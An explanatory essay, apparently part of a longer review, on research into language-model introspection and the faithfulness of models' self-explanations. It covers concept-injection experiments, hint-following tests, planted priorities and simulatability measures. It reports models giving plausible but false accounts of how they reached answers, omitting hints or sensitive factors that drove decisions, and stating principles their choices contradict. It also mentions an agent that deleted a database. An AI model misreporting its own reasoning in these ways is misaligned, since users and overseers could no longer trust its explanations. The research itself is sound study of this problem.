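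In one example, Gemini Pro 1.5 was asked for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The model wrote six lines in rhyming couplets, then listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision. These included jotting down phrases, picturing elephants on the savanna, and reading the poem aloud several times. It couldn't have read anything aloud, and this model didn't write any hidden drafts before it replied.

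Comșa and Shanahan consider a charitable reading, in which "thinking about the key characteristics of elephants" might correspond to activations representing those characteristics, and the remark about choosing a rhyme scheme might correspond to the way the first couplet made later couplets more likely. But they think it is far more likely that the model was imitating how people describe writing poems. If so, it could have given the same description no matter what happened inside the network, and an occasional correct detail would not make the description introspective.

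The other example concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. The network gives every possible token i a score sᵢ, and the software converts the scores into probabilities, using the temperature T:

P(i) = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, with scores of 2 and 0. At a temperature of 0.5, the software picks the higher-scoring token 98% of the time. At 1.5, it picks that token only 79% of the time, so the text becomes less predictable. Whoever runs the model can change the temperature from one conversation to the next, so the model can't know it from training. The model can't read the temperature in the context either, because it doesn't appear there.

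When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its sampling temperature, it usually answered that it didn't have one, and sometimes its answers seemed to be about body temperature. They had more success when they asked it to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether the temperature was high or low. At 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called the sentence simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents", noted the unconventional imagery, and answered "HIGH".

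In this case, the temperature affected the style of the sentence, the model reasoned about the style, and its reasoning led to the answer. Comșa and Shanahan accept this case and reject the poem because the causal chain here is clear. They report that the model's judgement is sometimes wrong, but don't say how often.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues object that anyone who read the sentence about relentless hordes could have guessed the temperature was high. They count a process as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about the model's internal states than any process available to a third party that takes no more computation. In their own temperature experiments, models could appear to introspect in the lightweight sense without meeting this stricter standard.

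The stricter definition is closer to what most people mean by introspection. A man who learns he has a fever from a thermometer hasn't introspected, since a nurse could have read it too. But the lightweight kind can still be useful. A user who sees only the word "HIGH" learns something about the setting, but a user who has also read the sentence learns little or nothing. With either kind, a model can be right for reasons other than luck, contrary to the sceptic's claim. But an engineer who already has the whole log could learn something new only from the stricter kind.

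### A sum with the wrong explanation

When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. This is a good justification of the answer, because the method is valid and gives 95, but it is a false account of how the model got there. The network had estimated the total and worked out the last digit separately.

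*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) cites this research as evidence that models can misdescribe the mechanisms they use to calculate. The mistake isn't surprising, because the model learned to imitate written explanations of addition, and training did nothing to make its explanations match its circuits. It would probably have given the same explanation if its circuits had used another method. If it had written out its working before answering, it might well have carried the 1 in the text, and the explanation would then have been correct.

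This is a demanding test, since few adults could explain how they know that 6 + 9 is 15. But a person can admit to not knowing, and instead of saying it didn't know, the model described a procedure it hadn't followed.

A model can describe itself correctly without introspecting. Lindsey mentions a case in which one mechanism judged whether the model knew about a given person or thing, while apparently separate mechanisms retrieved the facts. Such a model could correctly say that it has never heard of someone without checking what it can retrieve.

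Song and colleagues reported a broader negative result in 2025. Earlier research had found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did better than a different model trained to predict it, which looked like a sign of special access. Song's group pointed out that models predict one another better the more alike they are, and that every model is most like itself. Once they allowed for this, they found no additional advantage when a model predicted itself. An identical twin may likewise guess someone's reactions better than a stranger could, without being able to look into their mind. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, note that this research tested fairly small models on their knowledge of language, so the results might be better with larger models or other subjects.

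### Planting a thought

In most of these tests, researchers had to guess the model's internal state before they could judge its report. In 2025, Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, avoided this by creating the state with a technique called concept injection. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) compares the technique to neurosurgery.

The first step is to find a direction in the space of activations that represents a concept. For "bread", Lindsey gave Claude the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded the activations in one layer just before the reply began, and subtracted the average activations for other words:

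v = activations for "bread" − average activations for other words

The next step is to add this vector to the activations h while the model is dealing with something else, at a chosen strength α:

h′ = h + α × v

The word "bread" doesn't appear in the prompt. In the prompt, the researcher tells the model that "thoughts" can be injected into its network, and asks whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about. In control trials, the researcher gives the model the same prompt but injects nothing.

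Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets four criteria. It has to be accurate, and it has to be grounded, meaning that it would have been different if the internal state had been different. The state also has to influence the report internally, not through words the model has already written. This third criterion excludes the temperature example. Finally, the model has to represent that it is in the state before it says so, which Lindsey calls a metacognitive representation.

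The last criterion explains why the question is about detecting a thought. If a researcher pushes a model towards the word "love" and asks what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" because that is a natural way to answer, and then write "love" because the push has made that the most likely word, without noticing anything. To say whether there is an injected thought, it has to do more than repeat the word. Lindsey acknowledges that this is only indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation.

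The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. To succeed, a model had to say it detected a thought before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly. The best layer was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 control trials, neither model claimed to detect anything.

These rates make a "yes" far more informative than a "no". Suppose that a researcher injects a concept in half of all trials, that the model says yes in 20% of those, and that its true rate of false alarms is 3%, which is about as high as it could plausibly be after none in 100. Then a "yes" should raise a listener's probability that there was an injection from 50% to 87%:

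(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.03) = 0.87

A "no" should lower it only to 45%.

In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean" and Claude replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When the injection was too strong, the concept dominated the reply. With "dust", for example, Claude reported an actual speck of dust. Success also depended on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether Opus 4.1 was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection.

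Lindsey also checked that the models weren't mistaking the injection for part of the text, by injecting a word while Claude read an unrelated sentence. Opus 4.1 could often name a word related to the injected one when asked what it was thinking about, and repeat the sentence exactly when asked to.

### Does the injection just make the model say yes?

Injecting a vector disturbs the network, which might make it answer yes to many kinds of questions. To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Claude unrelated questions that it normally answers with no, and found no increase in yes answers.

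That control could miss a bias toward "yes", however, because a model is much less likely to say yes to some questions than to others. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an injection multiplies the odds of a "yes" by 20 for every question. If a model would otherwise say yes to "Can humans breathe underwater?" 0.01% of the time, it would now say yes 0.2% of the time, and hardly anyone would notice. If it would otherwise say yes to a strange question about injected thoughts 5% of the time, it would now say yes 51% of the time. The second result would look like introspection, although the injection multiplied the odds by the same amount both times.

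Researchers can catch such a bias by measuring the scores that the network gives to "yes" and "no", as well as counting its answers. *Introspection or entropy?* does this with open models, which anyone can download and examine. It replicates Anthropic's results on some of them, then tests whether injection makes the models more inclined to say yes only to the question about thoughts or also to factual questions unrelated to the concept. It concludes that current open models don't meet the criteria that separate introspection from reports that merely vary with an internal state.

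Lederman and Mahowald ran a much larger test on two open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. The models showed little general bias towards answering yes when asked simple factual questions. Lederman and Mahowald then asked questions closer to the original, such as whether another model had received an injection. When they injected concepts into certain layers, Qwen said yes to this about as often as to the question about itself. They therefore treat the yes answers at those layers as bias. They had interpreted this control differently in an earlier version of the paper, but later decided that their analysis was incomplete.

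At other layers, the question about the model itself got more yeses than any control, but the controls still produced some odd answers. At one layer and strength, Qwen answered that it felt as though it had hands in 29% of trials. In 16% of coherent replies, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. So some of the apparent detection is a tendency to agree that something strange is happening. Lederman and Mahowald think the rest is genuine detection. That is reasonable for those layers, but the effect could look much larger or smaller with a different layer and prompt.

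### Models that notice something and guess "apple"

When Lederman and Mahowald injected a concept at the most favourable layer, Qwen claimed to detect a thought in 53.9% of its usable replies. But it named the right concept in at most 13.9% of usable replies at any layer. Llama's highest rates were 31.7% for detecting a thought and 12.9% for naming the concept. Neither model gave a false alarm in the control trials, although there were only 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

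The wrong guesses had little to do with what the researchers had injected. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Most of the others were also common, concrete and pleasant words. When the researchers told Qwen to "Name a word", it gave "apple" a probability of 97%. If the model had been partly aware of the concept, its wrong guesses would probably have been related words, such as "cake" for "bread" or "sea" for "ocean".

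Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and that they name the right concept when they do because the injection keeps pushing them to talk about it. Three further experiments with Qwen support this. In the first, making the model say "Bread." instead of "Ok." before the question raised the rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points but the rate of detection by no more than 11.4. Llama showed a similar difference. In the second, the injection stopped before the reply began. Qwen detected it about as often as before, but at many layers it mentioned the concept much less. In the third, wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, whereas correct ones came after 15 to 43 words on average, depending on the layer.

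The result resembles what Nisbett and Wilson found in people, as Lederman and Mahowald note. The model has real information about its own processing but fills in the details with plausible guesses. This is a problem for anyone who asks a model why it acted. If the answer is "something odd affected my answer, and it was apples," the user may be right to believe that something odd had an effect but wrong to believe that it was apples, and both claims are worded with the same confidence.

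Lindsey's results for Claude look better in this respect, since the 20% includes only trials in which the model named the concept. But they don't show that Claude detected the concept rather than just an injection. Lindsey says it isn't surprising that a model that has noticed an injection goes on to talk about the injected concept, because injections make models do that anyway.

### Detection that doesn't reach the answer

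In Lindsey's main experiment, the injection continues while the model answers, so the model could be reacting to an ongoing disturbance. Pearson-Vogel and her colleagues ruled this out. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a smaller open model, while it processed the first part of a conversation, and stopped the injection before asking about it. They had written the model's first reply themselves, so the text was the same with or without an injection, and only the stored keys and values differed.

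By default, the model seemed not to detect the injection. Its probability of answering "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a document to the prompt that explained how a network can draw on its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one. These are the probabilities the network assigned to the next word, not the share of written replies that said yes.

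This contradicts the claim that only a model's words survive. The two conversations were worded identically, but the model's answers differed depending on what had happened inside it as it processed the words.

The researchers also looked at the intermediate layers using the logit lens, a method that takes a layer's activations and works out which word the model would choose if it stopped there. In layers 58 to 62 of 64, the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100%, then dropped sharply in the last few layers. So the network can carry information about its own state that it doesn't report. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that training may have discouraged models from claiming unusual abilities. They cite Macar and colleagues, who found that removing activation directions linked to refusing requests raised a model's detection rate for injections from 10.8% to 63.8% of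 trials, and its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3%.

If this explanation is right, a model's statement that it cannot introspect is no more trustworthy than its statement that it has done so. Gemini's statement that it had no temperature setting was false, and may have come from the same kind of training.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, unlike Lederman and Mahowald, found that the model's answers carried information about which concept they had injected. They gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts and measured how much its choice revealed about the right one, on a scale from 0 bits (nothing) to log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits (always right). With their best prompt, the model scored 1.66 bits. It almost always recognised "programming", but never "cats" or "bread".

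Lederman and Mahowald reply that this shows only that the effects of an injection persist, not that the model recognises them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the point. Their own results also give reasons for caution:

- The model did best, with 84% accuracy, when they asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and added a page of meaningless filler text.
- It did about as well when they wrongly told it that they had retrained the network as when they described the injection correctly.
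- In Llama 3.3 70B, the document that had helped Qwen lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.
- Injections hardly changed the answers to plain factual questions, but they shifted the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions that often confuse models, such as whether snakes have eyelids.

A reliable inner sense should not depend so heavily on the wording of the question. The effect of an earlier state on a later answer is well established here, but the case for calling it self-awareness is weak.

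Shashwat Singh, Tal Linzen and Shauli Ravfogel raise another problem, which Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite. Models that appear to detect injections can't reliably tell them from matching changes to the text they are reading. That suggests the models have a general mechanism for detecting anything unusual, whether in their own states or in the outside world.

### A year later

In *LLM Introspection*, published on 4 December, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of this research. Shiller repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of models, examined the relation between accurate answers and models' habit of denying that they have mental states, and tested how much of the evidence can be explained without introspection. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that other factors account for much of what looked like introspection. Shiller thinks this generally weakens the case for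 introspection, though it is too early for definite conclusions.

Only developers can inspect the internals of the models that most plausibly can introspect, so Shiller argues that researchers with that access now have to show that their models really differ from open ones. This demand is fair, because open models produce similar behaviour for reasons that often turn out to be shallow, and outsiders can't check whether the same reasons apply to Claude. Lindsey's results still count as evidence, since they include controls and the most capable models performed better. But the newest model in those experiments was Opus 4.1, so we can infer little from them about how well later models would do.

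### From planted thoughts to reasons

If an injection makes a model answer "yes" more often through some crude mechanical effect, a "yes" is still evidence of an injection, whether or not the model is self-aware. But other things could trigger the same effect. A model that also answers "yes" when asked whether it has hands would be an unreliable detector outside the laboratory, where nobody knows in advance what kind of disturbance to expect.

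A model that could detect every injected concept might still be unable to report its reasons. When the bank's model rejected Maria's loan application, the concept of her postcode was presumably active somewhere in the network, because the postcode was in her file. The concept would also have been active in applications where the postcode made no difference. To report that it rejected her because of her postcode, the model would need to detect that the postcode had changed how it processed her job history. None of the injection experiments ask a model to report this kind of influence.

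An injected concept is also out of place, and the evidence suggests that models notice it for that reason. A mechanism that detects unusual activity would miss a bias that affects every loan decision, just as people seldom notice an accent that everyone around them shares. The influences that users most need to hear about may be the ones this mechanism is least able to detect.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to a why question. Claude read a sentence and had to say the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey wrote the answer for it, using an unrelated word such as "bread". Asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually replied that it was an accident. When Lindsey repeated the test and injected the concept of bread while Claude read the sentence, Claude often said that it had meant to say the word. Injecting a different word didn't have this effect, nor did injecting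 "bread" after the answer.

So Claude relied on more than the conversation to decide whether it had meant the word, since the conversation was the same in both cases. It also consulted something from its earlier activations, roughly a record of what it had been about to say. This is the best evidence against the idea that a model can know its past actions only from the text. But when Claude accepted the word as its own, it also made up an explanation for why bread had come to mind. The real cause was a researcher adding numbers to its activations. Like the people who defended a photograph they hadn't chosen, Claude gave reasons for a choice that someone else had arranged.

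Two studies that Lindsey describes deal with reasons more directly. Betley and colleagues trained models to prefer risky options without describing this preference to them, and the models then called themselves risk-seeking when asked. Plunkett and colleagues trained versions of GPT-4o to choose between options using randomly selected weights for their features. The models could then report these weights accurately without seeing their own choices, and further training improved their reports. But these reports concern what a model generally does. A loan officer may know that she usually gives more weight to debts than to job changes and still be wrong about why she rejected Maria.

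A direct test would combine the two approaches. Researchers could plant a consideration in the network that changes a decision, then ask the model why it decided that way. For comparison, they would plant the same consideration just as strongly in cases where it didn't change the decision. If the model cited the consideration more often when it had changed the decision, and a reader couldn't tell from the full transcript when it had, the model would be reporting a reason and not just detecting the planted consideration.

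## Do models' stated reasons match and predict what they do?

Few researchers have the access needed to plant a consideration inside a network. It is much easier to plant one in the prompt or the training data and see whether the model mentions it. Researchers can also check whether a model's explanation of its behaviour helps people predict what it does next. Both tests bear on whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it names what actually drove the behaviour, and they can be run without deciding whether the model understands the question.

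### Hints the model doesn't mention

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples, which they had arranged so that the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. In the reasoning they wrote before answering, they justified (A) with arguments about the subject and almost never mentioned the pattern. So reasoning written before an answer can leave out something that influenced it.

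Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on models trained to write reasoning text. Its researchers added hints to questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning text mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of them.

Results vary by model. In a test on medical questions reported in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini followed hints toward wrong answers in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude acknowledged the hint about half the time, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. The 12 reasoning models in *Lie to Me* (2026) also differed in how easily hints swayed them, with the average share of answers that changed to match a hint ranging from 20% to 45%.

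*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a harsher test, in which researchers inserted the influence into the model's own reasoning text. In one version, they added a sentence about avoiding Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. In another, the inserted reason was hatred of humans. The researchers tested whether models that followed such reasoning would admit to it, and found that they would not.

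A model that doesn't mention a hint hasn't necessarily said anything false, but the omission is weak evidence that the hint didn't affect its answer. Suppose hints drive half of a model's answers, and the model mentions the hint in 25% of those cases and in 1% of the others (the 1% is an invented figure). A mention should then raise a reader's probability that the hint mattered from 50% to 96%, while an omission should lower it only to 43%.

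### Asking about the hint directly

Asking the model outright is fairer. One experiment in *Would this change your answer?* did this with two kinds of hint. In one, a user described a personal conflict, asked who was in the wrong, and added their own opinion. In the other, a multiple-choice question came with a cue, such as a Stanford professor's supposed view. The researchers ran each question ten times with the hint and ten times without it to see whether the hint made a difference. Then they showed the model its answer and asked whether removing the hint would change it.

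The table gives the share of "yes" replies, first where the hint made a difference and then where it did not. An answer is informative only if these two rates differ. The trained versions' training covered predicting the effects of other prompt edits, but not this task. The last column shows the results for Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model that read the same conversation.

| Model and hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
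|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100% / 100% | 82% / 9% | 67% / 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, multiple-choice cue | 99% / 99% | 83% / 53% | 75% / 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0% / 0% | 11% / 0% | 32% / 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, multiple-choice cue | 19% / 1% | 45% / 1% | 62% / 3% |

Before training, the small model answered yes to nearly everything, so its replies were uninformative. The large model almost always answered no. When it answered yes about a multiple-choice cue, it was usually right, but it missed four out of five cases. Training helped both models, but in three of the four rows the outside model still separated the cases better overall, so a user could have learned as much by showing the conversation to another capable model.

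### Priorities planted by training

A hint is either there or not, while most decisions involve weighing several things. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, planted whole sets of priorities. They made up decisions for 100 characters, so that Macbeth, for instance, was always choosing between condos and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes. Each attribute had a random weight w between −100 and +100, and the character took whichever option had the higher score:

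score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Here a₁ to a₅ are the option's values on the five attributes. Suppose Macbeth gives floor area a weight of 60 and ceiling height a weight of −30, and two condos are equal on the other attributes. The first rates 0.8 for area and 0.9 for ceiling height, so it scores 48 − 27 = 21. The second is smaller and has lower ceilings, rating 0.5 and 0.1, so it scores 30 − 3 = 27 and Macbeth chooses it.

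The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 such choices without ever stating a weight. They then had each model make 5,000 new choices and calculated the weights those choices implied. The models had learned the priorities well, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 between the planted weights and the weights they used. In separate conversations that contained no choices, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute.

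The reported weights correlated with the weights the models actually used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, so the reports accounted for 29% and 25% of the variation (the squared correlations). The reports were far from precise but much better than guesses. The original models, which hadn't learned these priorities, gave answers that correlated with the actual weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. They served as the outsiders that Nisbett and Wilson wanted for comparison in research on people, and their results suggest that common sense was almost useless for predicting the weights.

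Training the models on correct reports for half of the characters made their reports of the weights for the other half more accurate, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.75. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the best result obtained with people is about 0.80. The training also helped with new characters without planted weights, raising the correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. Common sense could explain some of that accuracy, since these weights, unlike the planted ones, were not random.

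Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Learning to choose like Macbeth may also have taught them to describe Macbeth's priorities, without the descriptions depending on how they choose. The reports would still be informative, because the same training would have shaped both the choices and the descriptions. But they could become inaccurate if later training changed how the models choose without changing how they describe their priorities.

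### When only the wording changes

The opposite kind of test checks whether a report changes when nothing relevant has. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, argues that a faithful report should stay the same when only the language around the situation changes. He had GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 try to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason. The models weren't told that the task was impossible. With each action, they also had to rate their "aversiveness" from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

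If the models noticed strain, they could use a tool that supposedly reset their internal state to baseline. The tool only returned a message that the reset was complete. After they used it, their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average. In one example, Claude went from "frustrated" with a rating of 5 to "cautiously optimistic" with a rating of 3. A neutral tool for checking the system's status lowered the ratings much less, by 0 to 0.57 points depending on the model. No model completed the task in any of 200 runs.

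Szeider found that the tool's description alone produced the drop, even when the tool returned a neutral message. He also told the models that such language was cosmetic and that they should rate only their progress on the task. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell. Claude stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely to support a conclusion.

The models may have written whatever fitted the story. Szeider also considers a more charitable interpretation, in which the description worked like a placebo by changing something in the model's processing, and the rating correctly reflected that change. On either interpretation, the rating is a bad guide to how the task is going.

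The experiment concerned ratings of a state rather than reasons for an act, so it counts most against remarks like the Replit agent's statement that it had panicked. That statement might have been shaped more by the emotional language around it than by anything that led to the deletion. The experiment counts less against an answer like "I rejected her because of her job changes", which refers to something in the file. Researchers could extend the test to such answers by rewording the why question, keeping the file the same, and checking whether the model's reason changes.

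### Using an explanation to predict

These tests work only when somebody knows what the relevant influence was, or that there was none. Lemkin didn't know why his agent had deleted the database. In such cases, researchers can judge an explanation by how well it helps a reader predict the model's behaviour, a property they call simulatability. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model whose explanation is that it refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". That would be a poor policy, but if the explanation is accurate, a reader can predict that the model will refuse to discuss bath bombs and will answer questions about poison.

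*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the test. In forward simulation, the reader predicts the model's answer from the question and the explanation. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees the question, the answer and the explanation, then predicts the model's answer to a changed question. Counterfactual simulation is closer to what Maria needs, since she wants to know what would happen if she paid off a debt.

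Yanda Chen and colleagues, who are not the group behind *Machine understanding*, developed the counterfactual version for language models in a 2024 paper. They measured how often predictors were right when they had the model's explanation, but a predictor might have been right without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) add a comparison with predictions made without the explanation in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They also point out that a changed question may test something the explanation doesn't cover. If a model explains that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea, a reader still can't predict whether it will say a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, because that depends on what it believes about dollar bills.

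To avoid such questions, Mayne and colleagues started from seven existing datasets. Six contain records about people, used to predict heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, whether an employee will leave, whether someone earns over $50,000, or whether a bank customer will open a term deposit. The seventh consists of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. The researchers turned the records into short descriptions and paired each one with another from the same dataset that differed in at most two details. The dilemmas needed a slightly different method. This gave 1,000 pairs per dataset, or 7,000 in all.

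One of 18 models answered the first question in a pair and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer to the second question, once without the explanation and once with it. Since a predictor that is already doing well has less room to improve, Mayne and colleagues divide the improvement by the most it could have been. They call the result Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG:

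NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the predictors have gained 9 points out of a possible 30:

(0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30

An NSG of 1 would mean that the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative NSG means that they made the predictions worse.

All 18 models produced explanations that helped on average. The smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, had the lowest NSG at 11%, and Gemma 3 4B had the highest at 37%. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 28% and GPT-5.2 reached 35%. Explanations tended to improve with model size among the smallest models, but not among the large commercial ones.

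Part of the gain came from correcting one type of error. When a model had given the same answer to both questions, the three weaker predictors wrongly expected a change in 30% to 39% of cases, and explanations roughly halved that rate. The two strongest predictors made this error less often. Their accuracy rose by about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others, and they gained a little less even after adjusting for their higher starting accuracy.

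The averages also hide large differences between subjects. NSG was 43% for diabetes and only 6% for the moral dilemmas. On those dilemmas, explanations from Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30%, so the predictors did worse with the explanations than without them.

The models gave their answer and explanation together, in random order, so the explanation could sometimes have helped produce the answer. The results may therefore not apply to a question asked after the fact, like Lemkin's. The explanations helped predictors more than the models' private reasoning did. For the Qwen models, an explanation of about 135 words was more useful than about 722 words of reasoning, perhaps because the important points were harder to find in the longer text.

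### Explanations that mislead everyone

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors predicted the second answer incorrectly after reading it. This happened in 6% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 8% for GPT-5.2 and 15% for Qwen 3 0.6B. The label is a little strong, because the definition doesn't require that any predictor would have been right without the explanation.

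In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of "not taking active measures." When the researchers swapped the genders, that principle still favoured going straight, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

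Both of GPT-5.2's choices killed the men, so a preference for saving women fits those choices better than the principle it gave. Two answers are too few to establish such a preference, especially since the model answered each question only once and might have answered differently on another run. But the principle would have misled anyone who relied on it.

In another dilemma, with five deaths either way, GPT-5.2's stated reason was that its choice was arbitrary and made only because it had to choose. This may have been accurate, like "No particular reason" from someone asked why they picked a number. It gets no credit under NSG, because nobody can predict an arbitrary choice.

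Models' explanations sometimes leave out details that affected their answers. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated a person's income, its explanation didn't mention race or marital status, although its estimate changed when those details did. Mayne and colleagues looked for a general tendency to hide the influence of sensitive details and didn't find one. In the income questions, highly misleading explanations were no more common when the two people described differed in race, sex or age than when they didn't, but they were more common when education or occupation differed. This is reassuring about the average case, but an individual applicant could still get an explanation that leaves out a detail that counted against her, such as her postcode.

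### Do people predict better too?

Models did the predicting in that study, but in most real cases a person reads the explanation. Hong and Roth tested both people and models as predictors in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They used yes/no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Their 28 volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

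The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% with the explanations, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700, a difference small enough that it could be chance. But the explanations made them much more confident in their predictions, raising their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The volunteers' comments show that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also applied to the next question, and hurt when a vivid but irrelevant detail led someone to abandon a correct prediction. One volunteer reasoned that because GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, it would also call police work dangerous.

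The gains were far larger when models did the predicting, averaging about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. But on the questions people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A high NSG among model predictors therefore doesn't show that the same explanations would help a person. Hong and Roth tested few people. The explanations came from GPT-4, which is now old, so newer models may do better.

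### A plausible policy or the real reason?

An explanation can improve predictions without naming what drove the answer. Suppose the bank's model rejects Maria because she often changes jobs, but tells her the reason was that her repayments exceed 40% of her income, a figure it never calculated. If applicants who often change jobs also tend to have heavy debts, someone who believed the explanation would still predict many of the model's other decisions correctly, because the stated rule roughly fits its behaviour.

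A test can catch this only if it includes cases where the stated reason and the real one predict different decisions. For example, if someone lowered Maria's debts and left her job history alone, the explanation would predict an approval, but the model would reject her again. Mayne and colleagues paired descriptions that differ in only one or two details, so a false explanation is less likely to benefit from such correlations than it would be with random pairs. It can still benefit, because an average score can include many pairs where both reasons predict the same decision.

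Mayne and colleagues tested a version of this objection, that any sensible explanation would help as much as the model's own. They replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. They also excluded predictors from the same family as the model that wrote the explanation. The table shows the average NSG for the three best models in each family.

| Model family | Own explanations | Other models' explanations |
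|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanations helped predictors more than other models' explanations did, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. But explanations from other models that had reached the same answer provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so the objection is largely right about that part of it.

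The remaining advantage is small but consistent, and one of the paper's examples suggests its source. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised how recently the person had joined, while Claude's cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. When a second description gave the employee more education and a longer time at the company, the two models disagreed. All five predictors were right when given the model's own explanation and wrong when given the other model's.

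So these explanations carry information about the model that gives them. Mayne and colleagues attribute the advantage to a model's special access to itself, but their comparison doesn't establish this, because the outside models were explaining their own answers rather than another model's. If GPT-5.2 tends to treat new employees as likely to leave, that tendency could shape both its decisions and its explanations. Its explanations would then fit its decisions better than Claude's would, even if they drew on nothing that happened during the particular decision.

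A tougher test would compare a model's predictions about itself with those of an outsider that had studied its past behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* did this by training Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on almost 24,000 examples each of how edits to a prompt had changed Qwen's behaviour, and doing the same with examples about Llama. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. These were small models answering yes or no, so larger ones that explain themselves in full might still be better at predicting themselves than an outsider is. Another group had found that the same two models did have this advantage in a narrower test with hints, and nobody has explained the difference.

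*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) studied explanations of text classifiers, simpler systems that sort texts into categories. A language model could often predict a classifier's output from the category names alone, and adding explanations changed few of its predictions. When the researchers hid the names, the best explanation was one that merely revealed them. NSG subtracts what predictors can do without the explanation, which deals with the first problem, and explanations can't reveal hidden names when nothing is hidden. But a low NSG may mean that the predictors ignored a good explanation, not that the explanation was bad.

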